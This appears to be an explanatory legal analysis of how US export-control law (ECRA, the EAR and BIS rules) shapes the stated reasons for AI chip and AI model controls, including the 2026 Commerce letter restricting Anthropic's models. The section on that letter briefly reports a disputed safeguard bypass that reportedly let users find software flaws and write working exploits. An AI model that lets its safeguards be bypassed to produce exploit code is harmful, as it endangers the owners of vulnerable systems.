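# How the Export Control Reform Act shapes the reasons the US government gives for AI chip controls

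## How does the US government control AI chip exports, and where does it give its reasons?

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), a law on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the detailed rules. Since October 2022 it has issued a series of rules on AI chips, aimed chiefly at China. Each begins with a preamble that explains what the rule does and why the government wants it. The preamble is normally the fullest public statement of the reasons for a chip control. Officials write it with the statute, rulemaking procedure and possible lawsuits in mind, and it is an open question how far these shape the reasons they give.

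### Licenses and the rules that require them

An export license is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Most exports don't need one. Exporting without a required license can be a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison per violation, according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), a Congressional Research Service overview. The State Department licenses most weapons, the Treasury runs economic sanctions, and Commerce, through BIS, licenses "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. AI chips are dual-use because the same processor can serve a hospital, an online shop or an army.

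The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated part of that power to the executive branch through the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses this authority to control AI chip exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which specify which exports need a license. ECRA has no expiration date, unlike the previous statute, from 1979, which expired for the last time in 2001. Presidents then kept the controls running under emergency powers until ECRA was enacted in 2018.

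Much of the EAR relies on a list that gives each controlled item a classification number, a technical description and an official "reason for control", a short label such as national security or regional stability. The main AI chip controls carry the regional stability label, which gives a reason of a kind but is too short to explain what officials expected AI to do.

A company that needs a license applies to BIS. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application, and each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. According to Fergusson and colleagues, a disagreement can go through three interagency committees and finally to the President. The EAR also set the reviewers' starting position. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review" the outcome is open. A change from one to the other can matter as much as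 a change to the list. BIS must give the statutory and regulatory basis for refusing a license, but the public seldom sees these decisions because the law requires BIS to keep certain licensing information confidential.

### Preamble and binding text

BIS publishes its rules in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal of regulations and notices. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, has the usual layout. It opens with a summary and a background section, explains each change in ordinary prose, cites the parts of ECRA that authorize the rule, and goes through a checklist of procedural requirements. A sentence beginning "For the reasons stated in the preamble" then introduces the amendments to the EAR. Everything before that sentence is the preamble,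 while the amendments after it enter the permanent code of regulations and exporters must obey them.

Reasons take up only a small part of a preamble. Most of the H200 rule's preamble describes the new conditions for a license, such as testing by an independent laboratory in the United States, and only a few sentences argue for the policy. Preambles are longer when BIS has critics to answer. BIS received 43 relevant public comments on 78 topics for its October 2023 rule, and it replied to many of them in the preamble, including complaints about complexity and lack of consultation (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

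BIS does not always write the rules it issues. When it released its latest chip rule in November 2026, it announced in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's forum for security policy. This makes it harder to infer what BIS thought from a rule's preamble, because the people who wanted the control, those who drafted the explanation and the officials who signed it may work in different parts of the government and hold different views about AI.

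### Three instruments

Most of the chip rules are interim final rules, which take effect without prior public comment and invite comments afterward. The November 2026 rule, for example, took effect when it was published on November 19, and comments are due by January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS can do this because ECRA exempts it from the usual duty to seek comments first under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how federal agencies make rules. The exemption also lets BIS issue a final rule with no comment period at all, as it did for the H200 rule.

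An end-use control requires a license because of what someone will do with an item. For example, under BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an exporter needs a license for advanced chips if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, includes China.

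That control closes a gap that BIS had left open. BIS had taken the position since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore rent time on one in, say, Malaysia. The new license requirement covers the chips that go into the data center and any later change in how the data center uses them. It applies above a threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Chips in the H200 class score below 21,000 each, so a data center would need more than 570 of them to reach the threshold.

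This control depends on where the customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it gets. An exporter does not have to ask whether the customer works for a military. The EAR defines "military end use" as use of an item by or for a foreign military. A rule's preamble can discuss military dangers at length even when its binding text never uses that category.

In an is-informed letter, which is usually unpublished, BIS tells one company that it now needs a license for specified exports. In August 2022, some weeks before the first public rule on such chips, Nvidia disclosed to investors that the government had told it to obtain a license before sending its A100 and H100 chips to China. These letters have no preamble, so outsiders have no official explanation to examine unless the company or the government discusses the letter.

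### The main chip rules

BIS began with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which it released on October 7, 2022 and revised a year later. It issued two more interim final rules in the last weeks of the Biden administration. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) covers chips, chipmaking equipment and foreign goods made with US technology, and *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) is usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The two 2026 rules come from the second Trump administration.

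| Date | Form | What the rule did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Interim final | Created the first controls on advanced computing chips for China, and on items for supercomputers and chipmaking there |
| October 2023 | Interim final | Rewrote the chip thresholds and extended the license requirements to more countries |
| December 2024 | Interim final | Extended US controls over foreign-made items and revised those on advanced computing and chipmaking equipment |
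| January 2025 | Interim final | Set worldwide license requirements for AI chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced AI models (the AI Diffusion Rule) |
| January 2026 | Final | Moved H200-class chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions |
| November 2026 | Interim final | Added the control on remote access, required licenses for five more countries and rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

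The AI Diffusion Rule formally took effect on publication, but BIS gave exporters 120 days, until mid-May 2025, before they had to comply with most of it (*Advanced Compute Resources*). That same month, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, though the text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. Older requirements continued to apply meanwhile. In its May 31 guidance, BIS reminded exporters that they still needed a license to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, regardless of the chips' destination (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The AI Diffusion Rule is therefore good evidence of how one administration explained itself in January 2025, but poor evidence of what exporters had to do.

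### The claim to be tested

One account of these rules goes as follows. Officials wanted the controls partly because they expected AI to become very powerful, perhaps soon. Legal standards then led them to write about military end uses instead, because foreign armies and weapons are the familiar business of export control. The account contains three separate statements:

1. Officials who shaped the controls held forecasts of very powerful AI, and those forecasts were part of why they wanted the controls.
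2. The preambles understate those forecasts, by leaving them out or by giving them less weight than the officials did.
3. The law caused the understatement, whether through the statute's criteria, the rulemaking procedure or the prospect of lawsuits.

Each of these claims could be true without the next. Officials might have held strong views about the future of AI and stated them in the preambles, leaving no gap to explain. Or they might have left those views out for reasons unrelated to law, such as secrecy or diplomacy.

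Speeches, interviews and memoirs are evidence of what officials believed, and the text of the rules shows what they published. It is much harder to establish that the law affected what they wrote. That requires evidence that the same people would have written something else under a different law. A preamble full of military language is not enough, because officials who cared only about military uses would have written the same preamble.

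For this claim, a forecast is a statement about what AI will be able to do in the future, with a date or a probability attached. "AI will probably design weapons better than human experts by 2030" is a forecast. "The Chinese military trains targeting software on American chips" describes a present military use, which an intelligence analyst could check today. Much official writing falls between the two. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2023 that advanced AI models "can be used to improve" weapons, which states a possibility without a date or probability.

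The November 2026 rule refers throughout to "Super Intelligence" chips and models because, according to a footnote, an executive order made that the official term for "Artificial Intelligence." BIS is using it for chips already on sale, though a newcomer might read it as a prediction about machines that outthink people.

Outside observers sometimes describe the controls as having a broader purpose than a military one. The law firm Morrison Foerster, for instance, describes them as part of an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power needed for frontier AI models "for military and civilian purposes". This is the firm's interpretation of the policy, and it does not show how capable anyone in government expected those models to become.

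A military reason can also depend on a forecast. Suppose an official wants chip controls because they expect AI to transform warfare within five years. A preamble that cites military modernization would report the official's concern truthfully but omit the premise about how capable AI will be and how soon. That omission would fall short of pretext, which means stating a reason other than the real one. But it would leave out the part of the argument most open to dispute, so a reader who doubts the five-year forecast would have no way of knowing that the policy depends on it.

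## What reasons for a control does the statute allow?

The Export Control Reform Act lists the acceptable reasons for a control in section 4811 of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, which Congress headed "Statement of policy". If the law pushes officials toward military language, this list is the obvious place to look for evidence. Many of its clauses concern armies and weapons, but a few do not, and those are broad enough to cover a forecast about AI that never mentions a military.

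### The statement of policy, clause by clause

Paragraph (1) gives two general purposes. Under (1)(A), the United States restricts exports that "would make a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, where that would harm US national security. Under (1)(B), it restricts exports when this is necessary to "further significantly" its foreign policy or to meet its declared international obligations. "Military potential" is broad, because a shipyard or a physics faculty adds to what a country could field later. Congress also wrote the test in (1)(A) in the conditional, so officials have to predict what an export would do in order to apply it.

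Paragraph (2) lists narrower purposes, lettered (A) to (G). Clause (A) covers dangerous uses: the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction or conventional weapons, destabilizing purchases of conventional weapons, terrorism, military programs that could threaten the United States or its allies, and deliberate disruption of critical infrastructure. An official who relies on (A) has to name a use. Clause (B) covers preserving the "qualitative military superiority" of the United States. Superiority is relative, so a rival's progress counts even if nobody can point to a particular threatening program. Clause (C) covers strengthening the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the military.

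Clause (D) covers foreign policy, including protecting human rights and promoting democracy. The government could use it to justify a control on surveillance cameras without making any claim about a foreign army. Clauses (E) and (F) cover international agreements and the ability of US forces to operate with NATO and other close allies. Clause (G) is more of an instruction than a reason. It directs the government to focus its national security controls on core technologies and other items that could pose a serious threat.

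The most important paragraph for AI is (3), in which Congress declared that national security requires the United States to "maintain its leadership" in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. Read alone, that sentence makes a technological lead a security interest in its own right. Congress added that leadership requires American companies to be competitive in global markets, and that the government must keep evaluating how its controls affect that competitiveness to avoid damaging US leadership. These later sentences protect American sellers from excessive controls. Congress seems to have been thinking at least as much about American companies losing customers to foreign competitors as about foreign laboratories catching up.

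The Bureau of Industry and Security used the idea in the same way when it announced its November 2026 rule. It called the United States the global leader in advanced computing and said the country was committed to promoting American technology worldwide. It gave its reason for restrictions in a separate clause about threats to national security.

Paragraphs (4) to (10) are mostly about running the system well. Congress preferred controls that other countries share, and wanted the government to limit its unilateral controls on widely available goods to protecting specific interests. Paragraph (8) calls for the flexibility to address "new threats in the future", and paragraph (10) for a regular process to identify emerging technologies of concern. Congress did not require anywhere in section 4811 that a danger exist today, or set a minimum probability for a future one. The statute restricts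 what a reason can be about far more than how distant or uncertain the danger can be.

### Do the limiting words bind anyone?

Congress wrote limits into the policy. Under paragraph (1), the United States is to use export controls only after "full consideration" of the economic impact and "only to the extent necessary" for the purposes listed. Under paragraph (11), the government may use its authority only "in furtherance of all of the objectives" in paragraphs (1) through (10).

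It makes more sense to read paragraph (11) as barring BIS from pursuing one objective and disregarding the rest than as requiring every control to serve every objective. A rule meant to slow a rival's AI would then still have to take account of American exporters. The second reading is the literal one, but it would rule out almost every control. It is hard to see, for example, how a license requirement for chips going to China helps NATO forces work together.

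The two phrases in paragraph (1) are much older than the AI chip rules. Congress used them in the Export Administration Act of 1979, ECRA's predecessor. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, a student note in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, treats them as a real restraint and concludes that BIS should control AI only after an economic impact assessment. A careful agency might do that, but section 4811 requires less. The section does not define "full consideration" or require BIS to publish an analysis, quantify the cost or show that a milder control would have failed.

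At one point Cremean also lists only two permitted purposes: restraining a foreign military and honoring an obligation to an ally. That leaves out the broadest language in paragraph (1), which covers foreign policy. The President largely decides US foreign policy, and so has a great deal of say over what is "necessary" to further it.

Since Congress also shielded most decisions under ECRA from ordinary court review, the limits probably constrain mainly officials who choose to take them seriously. Within the government, an official who thinks a proposed control is too costly can cite the limits against it, which may have some effect. The limits also give whoever drafts the preamble a reason to include a few sentences on cost and necessity. But they don't favor one kind of danger over another. If anything, a forecast with a specific date would help show that a control is necessary, because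 it explains why the control can't wait.

### The general power and the emerging technologies process

Section 4812, *Authority of the President*, gives the President the power to pursue the purposes stated in section 4811. To carry out the policy in paragraphs (1) to (10) of that section, the President "shall control" the export of items under US jurisdiction, their shipment from one foreign country to another, and their transfer within a country. Because chips are items, BIS can require a license for them without showing a link to a weapon, an army or a spy agency, although some of its other powers do require such a link.

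The same section requires the President to "maintain the leadership of the United States" in science, engineering, research, manufacturing and foundational technology, without paragraph (3)'s warnings about competitiveness. It also requires the President to protect American technological advances by prohibiting unauthorized transfers of technology, particularly where a country may pose a significant threat. Together these duties support a control meant to preserve a lead better than paragraph (3) does. But they describe what the President must do while carrying out the section 4811 policy, so it isn't clear that they add a new purpose. Also, "technology" in export control usually means know-how rather than products such as chips.

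Congress wrote a separate procedure for new technologies in section 4817 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*. It requires federal agencies to run an ongoing joint process to identify the emerging and foundational technologies they consider "essential to the national security of the United States". Congress defined neither "emerging" nor "foundational". The law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* explains that the section grew out of a dispute over foreign investment. Bills introduced in late 2017 would have let the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States also examine American companies' investments abroad, because those could leak technology. Congress instead chose to address the leaks through export controls, with a chance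 for the public to comment.

According to the text on FindLaw, the people running the process must weigh three things:

- how far foreign countries have developed the technology;
- what a control might do to its development in the United States;
- how well a control would limit its spread abroad.

They must also include a notice and comment period. Cremean applies the three factors to AI controls in general and finds that hardware controls do poorly. In Cremean's assessment, these controls may have marginal short-term benefits and be counterproductive overall.

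These are sensible policy questions, but BIS does not have to answer them under section 4817 to control chips. The section 4817 process covers only technologies that the foreign investment law does not already list as critical, and that list includes items BIS controls for regional stability, such as AI chips. BIS can instead use its general power under section 4812, which an agency that wants to act quickly has reason to prefer because it has no comment step of its own.

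Section 4817 is still useful evidence of how BIS understood "national security" before it wrote any of the chip rules. In 2018 the agency asked the public for criteria for identifying emerging technologies and put forward 14 categories, including AI. In its notice, as quoted by Defense Daily, BIS gave examples of what might make a technology essential to national security: potential uses in conventional weapons, intelligence collection, weapons of mass destruction or terrorism, or a "qualitative military or intelligence advantage" for the United States. In 2020 BIS proposed to judge foundational technologies by whether a "present or potential application or capability" posed a threat.

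BIS was willing to consider uses that did not exist yet. But its 2018 examples were all military, intelligence or terrorist uses, even though Congress had just declared technological leadership part of national security. BIS gave these examples in a request for ideas, with little at stake, four years before the first chip rule. This suggests that the agency already used military vocabulary out of habit, regardless of what the law later added.

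### Why AI chips come under "regional stability"

BIS lists fourteen "reason for control" labels in the EAR, among them missile technology, nuclear nonproliferation, crime control and short supply. None refers to technological leadership, economic security or AI. An official who adds a chip to the Commerce Control List has to choose from these labels, whatever their own reasons for the control.

"National security" is one of the fourteen, but BIS uses regional stability for AI chips, probably for historical reasons. The United States has coordinated many of its national security controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on exports of conventional weapons and dual-use goods. When Wassenaar stopped covering certain items, the US government wanted to keep controlling them on its own. The old statute limited how long it could do so on national security grounds,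 and the Department of Commerce explained in a 2005 report that it had substituted regional stability controls. The practice seems to have outlived that statute. In the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the heading in the *Regional stability* section still ends with a statement that only the United States maintains these controls.

*Regional Stability* (2007), a chapter of an official report on foreign policy controls, described the traditional targets of regional stability controls as goods designed or modified for military purposes and dual-use goods that can be used to make military equipment. An AI chip in a commercial data center is usually neither, so BIS has stretched the category to cover it.

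BIS has to say very little when it uses the heading. The section opens by describing the controls as support for US foreign policy, which puts them under (1)(B) of the statute as much as under the military clause. Its general test for license applications is whether the export "could contribute directly or indirectly to any country's military capabilities" in a way that would upset a region's military balance. That test applies to individual licenses, not to the decision to write a rule. Its wording covers AI chips, but a more specific policy for chips takes precedence. Under the version of that policy in force in June 2026, reviewers started from a presumption of denial for most advanced chips going to China, so they could refuse a license without judging the military balance in East Asia.

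The word "regional" has not limited the controls much either. In June 2026 the section still contained the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement for the most advanced chips. The November 2026 rule went back to requirements for particular groups of countries and, as Morrison Foerster report, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. The concern with Brazil is that chips might be sent on to another country, which has little to do with the military balance in South America.

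### One forecast under each ground

Suppose an official wants a chip control because of a forecast that "AI may automate AI research within five years and give the leading country a lasting advantage." The forecast leaves open what kind of advantage the leader would get, and most of the results below depend on which kind it is.

| Ground | How the forecast fits | What the official would have to add |
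|---|---|---|
| Foreign military potential, 4811(1)(A) | Must be restated as a military risk | A rival's lead in AI would strengthen its armed forces and harm US security |
| Foreign policy, 4811(1)(B) and (2)(D) | Fits as it stands | Keeping the lead in AI is a US foreign policy aim, and the control would further it significantly |
| Threatening military programs, 4811(2)(A)(iv) | Must be restated as a military risk | A foreign military program would use the resulting AI |
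| Weapons proliferation, destabilizing arms purchases, terrorism, attacks on infrastructure, 4811(2)(A) | Does not fit | A different forecast, about a particular weapon or kind of attack |
| US military superiority, 4811(2)(B) | Must be restated as a military risk | The lasting advantage would be a military one |
| Defense industrial base, international agreements, work with allied forces, human rights | Does not fit | A separate argument for each |
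| Technological leadership, 4811(3) and 4812(b)(4) | Fits as it stands | The control would protect the US lead more than it would hurt it |
| Emerging technologies, 4817 | Fits as it stands, if a lasting lead is "essential to the national security" | Answers on the three factors, and a comment period |
| Regional stability licensing test | Must be restated as a military risk | The export could upset a region's military balance |

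An official can use the leadership ground without a military premise, but the argument is difficult. Suppose American chip companies earn a great deal in China and spend much of it on research. Cutting off those sales would reduce both the computing power available to Chinese AI companies and the research money that supports the American lead. The forecast makes both effects more important but doesn't show which is larger. An opponent of the control could cite the same paragraph of the statute, and more of its text would probably support the opponent than the official.

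Foreign policy is the easiest of the statute's reasons to support with the forecast. Once a President has made staying ahead in AI an aim of US policy, an official can cite the forecast to explain why that aim is urgent, without mentioning the military.

To use the military grounds, the official also has to restate the forecast as a military risk. The official might write, "Within five years AI may automate AI research, and a rival that got there first could improve its weapons faster than we could respond." That satisfies (1)(A) and keeps every part of the forecast. The sentence "Advanced chips can support military modernization" points to the same ground but omits the date, the automation of research and the lasting lead, so a reader can no longer dispute them. The statute permits either sentence, so an official who leaves out the forecast is making a choice that section 4811 does not require.

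### How far does "national security" stretch?

Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, finds no clear limit to what "national security" covers in ECRA. The article discusses the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies and other parties that need a license to receive American goods, and how BIS's decisions would fare after *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court ruling that told courts to stop deferring to agencies on ambiguous statutes. Moloney counts nineteen uses of "national security" in the Act, in contexts ranging from weapons of mass destruction to market competition. No provision explicitly makes economic security a ground for controls. Moloney suggests that invoking economic security openly might be "more honest", and safer from challenge, than stretching national security to cover marginal cases.

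Moloney's example is Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chip company that BIS added to the Entity List in October 2018. Moloney thinks the government most likely feared for the long-term viability of American chipmaking. The passage Moloney quotes from the *Federal Register* notice refers in general terms to a significant risk that the company would become involved in activities that could harm US national security interests. But in its press release of October 29, 2018, the Commerce Department tied an economic worry to a military one, saying that Jinhua's added production threatened the American suppliers of components for US military systems.

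Cremean is less troubled by the breadth, arguing that policymakers drafted ECRA broadly on purpose, with emerging technologies and China in mind. Cremean also argues that paragraph (3) made market leadership a matter of national security, so the government can impose controls "whenever U.S. market leadership is threatened". That conclusion goes too far, since most of paragraph (3) is about sparing American companies from controls. But Cremean is right that the broad drafting was deliberate. In section 4812, Congress limited one power to listed weapons and to foreign military, security and intelligence services, while leaving the power over items general.

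Moloney raises a possible counterargument, the rule of interpretation that Congress doesn't hide large powers in vague or minor provisions. A court could use it to hold that paragraph (3) doesn't cover economic security. The rule would be an awkward fit, though, because a numbered paragraph in the Act's opening statement of policy is fairly prominent.

Both writers expect courts to side with BIS. Moloney relies on *Changji Esquel*, a 2022 case about a textile company that BIS had put on the Entity List over human rights abuses. The provision that creates the list refers to the dangerous uses in (2)(A), not to human rights, which appear in (2)(D). The appeals court still let the listing stand, reasoning that Congress could not be expected to spell out every power it gave the agency.

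The contested controls are mostly those whose real aim is to protect American sales. A forecast that one country will gain a lasting lead in AI concerns national power as well as money, and it falls well within the terms Congress used. Section 4811 would give an official little reason to avoid publishing it.

The statute's breadth may also lead BIS to explain less. If nearly anything can count as national security, BIS can meet the standard just by reciting the phrase. The Commerce Department's press release on Jinhua gave a specific reason for listing the company, but Moloney finds that the formal notices of new Entity List entries often give little detail about why the government sees a threat. Likewise, the preamble to a chip rule may leave out a forecast about AI because Congress required so little explanation that officials had no need to include one.

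## Which powers work only if there is a military or weapons link?

BIS can rely on the broad purposes in section 4811 when it controls items such as chips. It can use some of its other powers only if it first names a particular danger, such as a missile program or a foreign military intelligence service. An official who wants to use one of these powers because of a forecast about AI still has to cite such a danger. If the law leads officials to give military reasons, this effect should be strongest for these powers.

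### Americans who help Chinese chip plants

BIS's power over items doesn't extend to everything a chip plant needs. An American engineer who repairs a Japanese machine in Wuhan with Japanese parts may not be exporting anything that BIS controls. To stop the engineer, BIS has to use a separate power over the activities of "United States persons", a term that covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States.

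Section 4812 of the U.S. Code limits this power to activities relating to "specific" nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants that make ingredients for chemical weapons, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and certain foreign services. The preamble to a January 2021 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*, gave the last entry as "foreign military intelligence services". Congress widened it to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services" on December 23, 2022. So when BIS wrote its first chip rule in October 2022, the list did not include another country's ordinary armed forces, and it has never included advanced chips or AI.

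BIS used the list's weapons entries to restrict US persons' work with Chinese chip plants. The EAR forbid US persons to "support" anything on the list without a license, and support includes any contract, service or job that a person knows "may assist or benefit" a listed item. The EAR also let BIS inform people, privately or in the *Federal Register*, that they need a license because an activity "could involve" support. In October 2022, BIS used the *Federal Register* to tell all US persons that they needed a license to ship items outside the EAR, such as many foreign-made machines, to Chinese plants producing advanced chips, to help others ship them, or to service them there. The August 2026 eCFR text of *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* still bases this requirement on possible support for "weapons of mass destruction-related end uses".

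That reason depends on two further steps: the plant making processors for supercomputers, and a weapons laboratory using those supercomputers to model a nuclear explosion or a missile in flight. Both steps are plausible. Congress also set a low standard in a related provision of the U.S. Code (2023), which lets Commerce require a license for activities that "may support" work on the same kinds of weapons.

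But the details of the control have much more to do with chipmaking than with weapons. One paragraph covers listed chipmaking equipment "regardless of end use or end user". Another leaves out packaging and testing that don't change how advanced a chip is. BIS also exempts individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in certain allied countries, such as the Netherlands, even though a repaired machine would help a weapons program just as much no matter who employed the person who fixed it. BIS may have preferred to leave those companies to their own governments' rules, which makes sense if the aim is to manage the supply of chipmaking equipment.

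In 2022, officials would have had to justify the control with the same sentence whether they feared Chinese nuclear weapons or Chinese AI, so a reader can't tell from it which fear motivated them. The limits on the power also affected the form of the control, because BIS had to write a notice about work that might support weapons. Without those limits, it could have simply required a license for work at the plants.

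After Congress added foreign militaries in general to the statute's list in December 2022, BIS could have tried to tie the chip plants to the Chinese armed forces. In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed using the wider power for new controls on "military-support end users". Two years later, the general prohibitions on US persons still covered military intelligence but not militaries in general, and BIS still tied the chip plants to weapons of mass destruction. The old statute can explain why BIS first chose the weapons link, but not fully why BIS kept it after the amendment. That looks more like inertia or a wish not to disturb wording that had worked. The wider list doesn't mention chipmaking either, so BIS would still need a link of some kind today.

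### Nvidia's two letters

An is-informed letter depends on the same kind of finding but applies to one company. Several sections of the EAR let BIS send one, each covering a particular end use. BIS has to find an "unacceptable risk" that someone will use the company's items for that purpose or divert them to it, but it doesn't have to show that the buyer has done anything wrong. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, and they often precede public restrictions.

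| EAR section | Danger that BIS has to name | Apparent use |
|---|---|---|
| 744.6 | Support by US persons for weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence | October 2022 notice about Chinese chip plants |
| 744.21 | Military end use or military end user | August 2022 letter to Nvidia |
| 744.22 | Military-intelligence end use or end user | June 2026 letter to Anthropic |
| 744.23 | Supercomputers, advanced chipmaking or chipmaking equipment | April 2025 letter to Nvidia |

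Nvidia disclosed its first letter in a securities filing in August 2022. It reported that the government wanted to address the risk of A100 and H100 chips going to a "military end use" or "military end user" in China or Russia, which are the terms of section 744.21. In April 2025 Nvidia reported a new license requirement for the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for the Chinese market to stay within the 2023 limits. This time the government's stated concern was that the chip might be used in a supercomputer in China or diverted to one, which matches section 744.23.

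BIS could not have cited section 744.23 in August 2022 because it did not create the section until October. It created the section under its general power over items, which requires no military link. The section covers supercomputers, which the EAR define by computing capacity and physical size, regardless of owner or purpose. By 2025, BIS could therefore cite the section in letters about AI chips without showing a military link, and it apparently did.

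The two letters came from different administrations and concerned different chips, so officials may also have had different worries. The controls on the A100 and H100 make a better comparison. Six weeks after Nvidia received the first letter, BIS released the October 2022 rule, which put chips of that class on the Commerce Control List for regional stability. The chips and the main destination were the same, and officials had presumably not changed their minds about AI in that time. But the formal reason changed from military end use to regional stability because BIS was using a different power.

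In Nvidia's case, the legal requirement for a military link determined the reason BIS gave but had little effect on what the control did. BIS could have listed the chips from the start if it had been ready to publish a rule. The pressure to cite a military end use in August 2022 also came from BIS's own regulations. BIS can add new end uses to those regulations when the existing ones don't suit it, but when it is in a hurry it has to choose from those already there.

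### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Commerce used an is-informed letter on AI models for the first time in June 2026. Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, had warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and held it back from wide release. On June 9 it released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards meant to block its use for cybersecurity tasks. A person close to the company said Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval for the release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn.

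Three days later, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His letter required the company, until further notice, to get a license to export, reexport or transfer Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in NewsTimes, 2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

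The reason for the letter is disputed. According to public reporting summarized in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, a US company told senior officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. The bypass reportedly let users find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, adds that at least one security researcher who saw the underlying work called it defensive research. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and Anthropic's response that the government never raised this concern with the company.

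The government may also have had a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security reported speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out. The public evidence doesn't settle whether it was, and Lutnick's letter contained too little detail to help.

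Reporters who had seen the letter disagreed on whether it gave a reason. Bloomberg wrote that Lutnick "gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary", while Reuters wrote that he acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Both descriptions are fair. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. That phrase comes almost word for word from the EAR, and readers who expect a reason to include supporting facts would not count it as one.

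On June 26 Lutnick partly relaxed the order by letting certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but he did not do the same for Fable 5. Anthropic described the approved users as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list of approved users "at any time". Commerce withdrew the whole order on June 30, eighteen days after it began, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

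### Why two legal grounds?

Lutnick relied on section 744.22(b) of the EAR and on the Act's emerging-technologies provision, section 4817(b)(1). The EAR section is narrow. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, which contains the section, defines a "military-intelligence end user" as an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. The section applies to China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a few countries under stricter US restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea.

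Mayer Brown thinks the finding of risk had some basis in public reports of the models' hacking abilities. A spy agency would clearly want a tool that finds unknown flaws in other countries' software. The worldwide reach, which the firm calls unprecedented, is harder to justify. Canada and Japan are not on the list of countries, and Lutnick did not explain how an ordinary Fable user in Canada would help the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

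Commerce's best answer is the risk of diversion, since a Russian officer can open an account under a false name from almost anywhere, and section 744.22 covers the Russian service "wherever located". But the section lets BIS require licenses for "specific exports", and a ban on all use by foreigners is hard to call specific. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the published letter, calls the choice of this section odd and notes that Lutnick identified no military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

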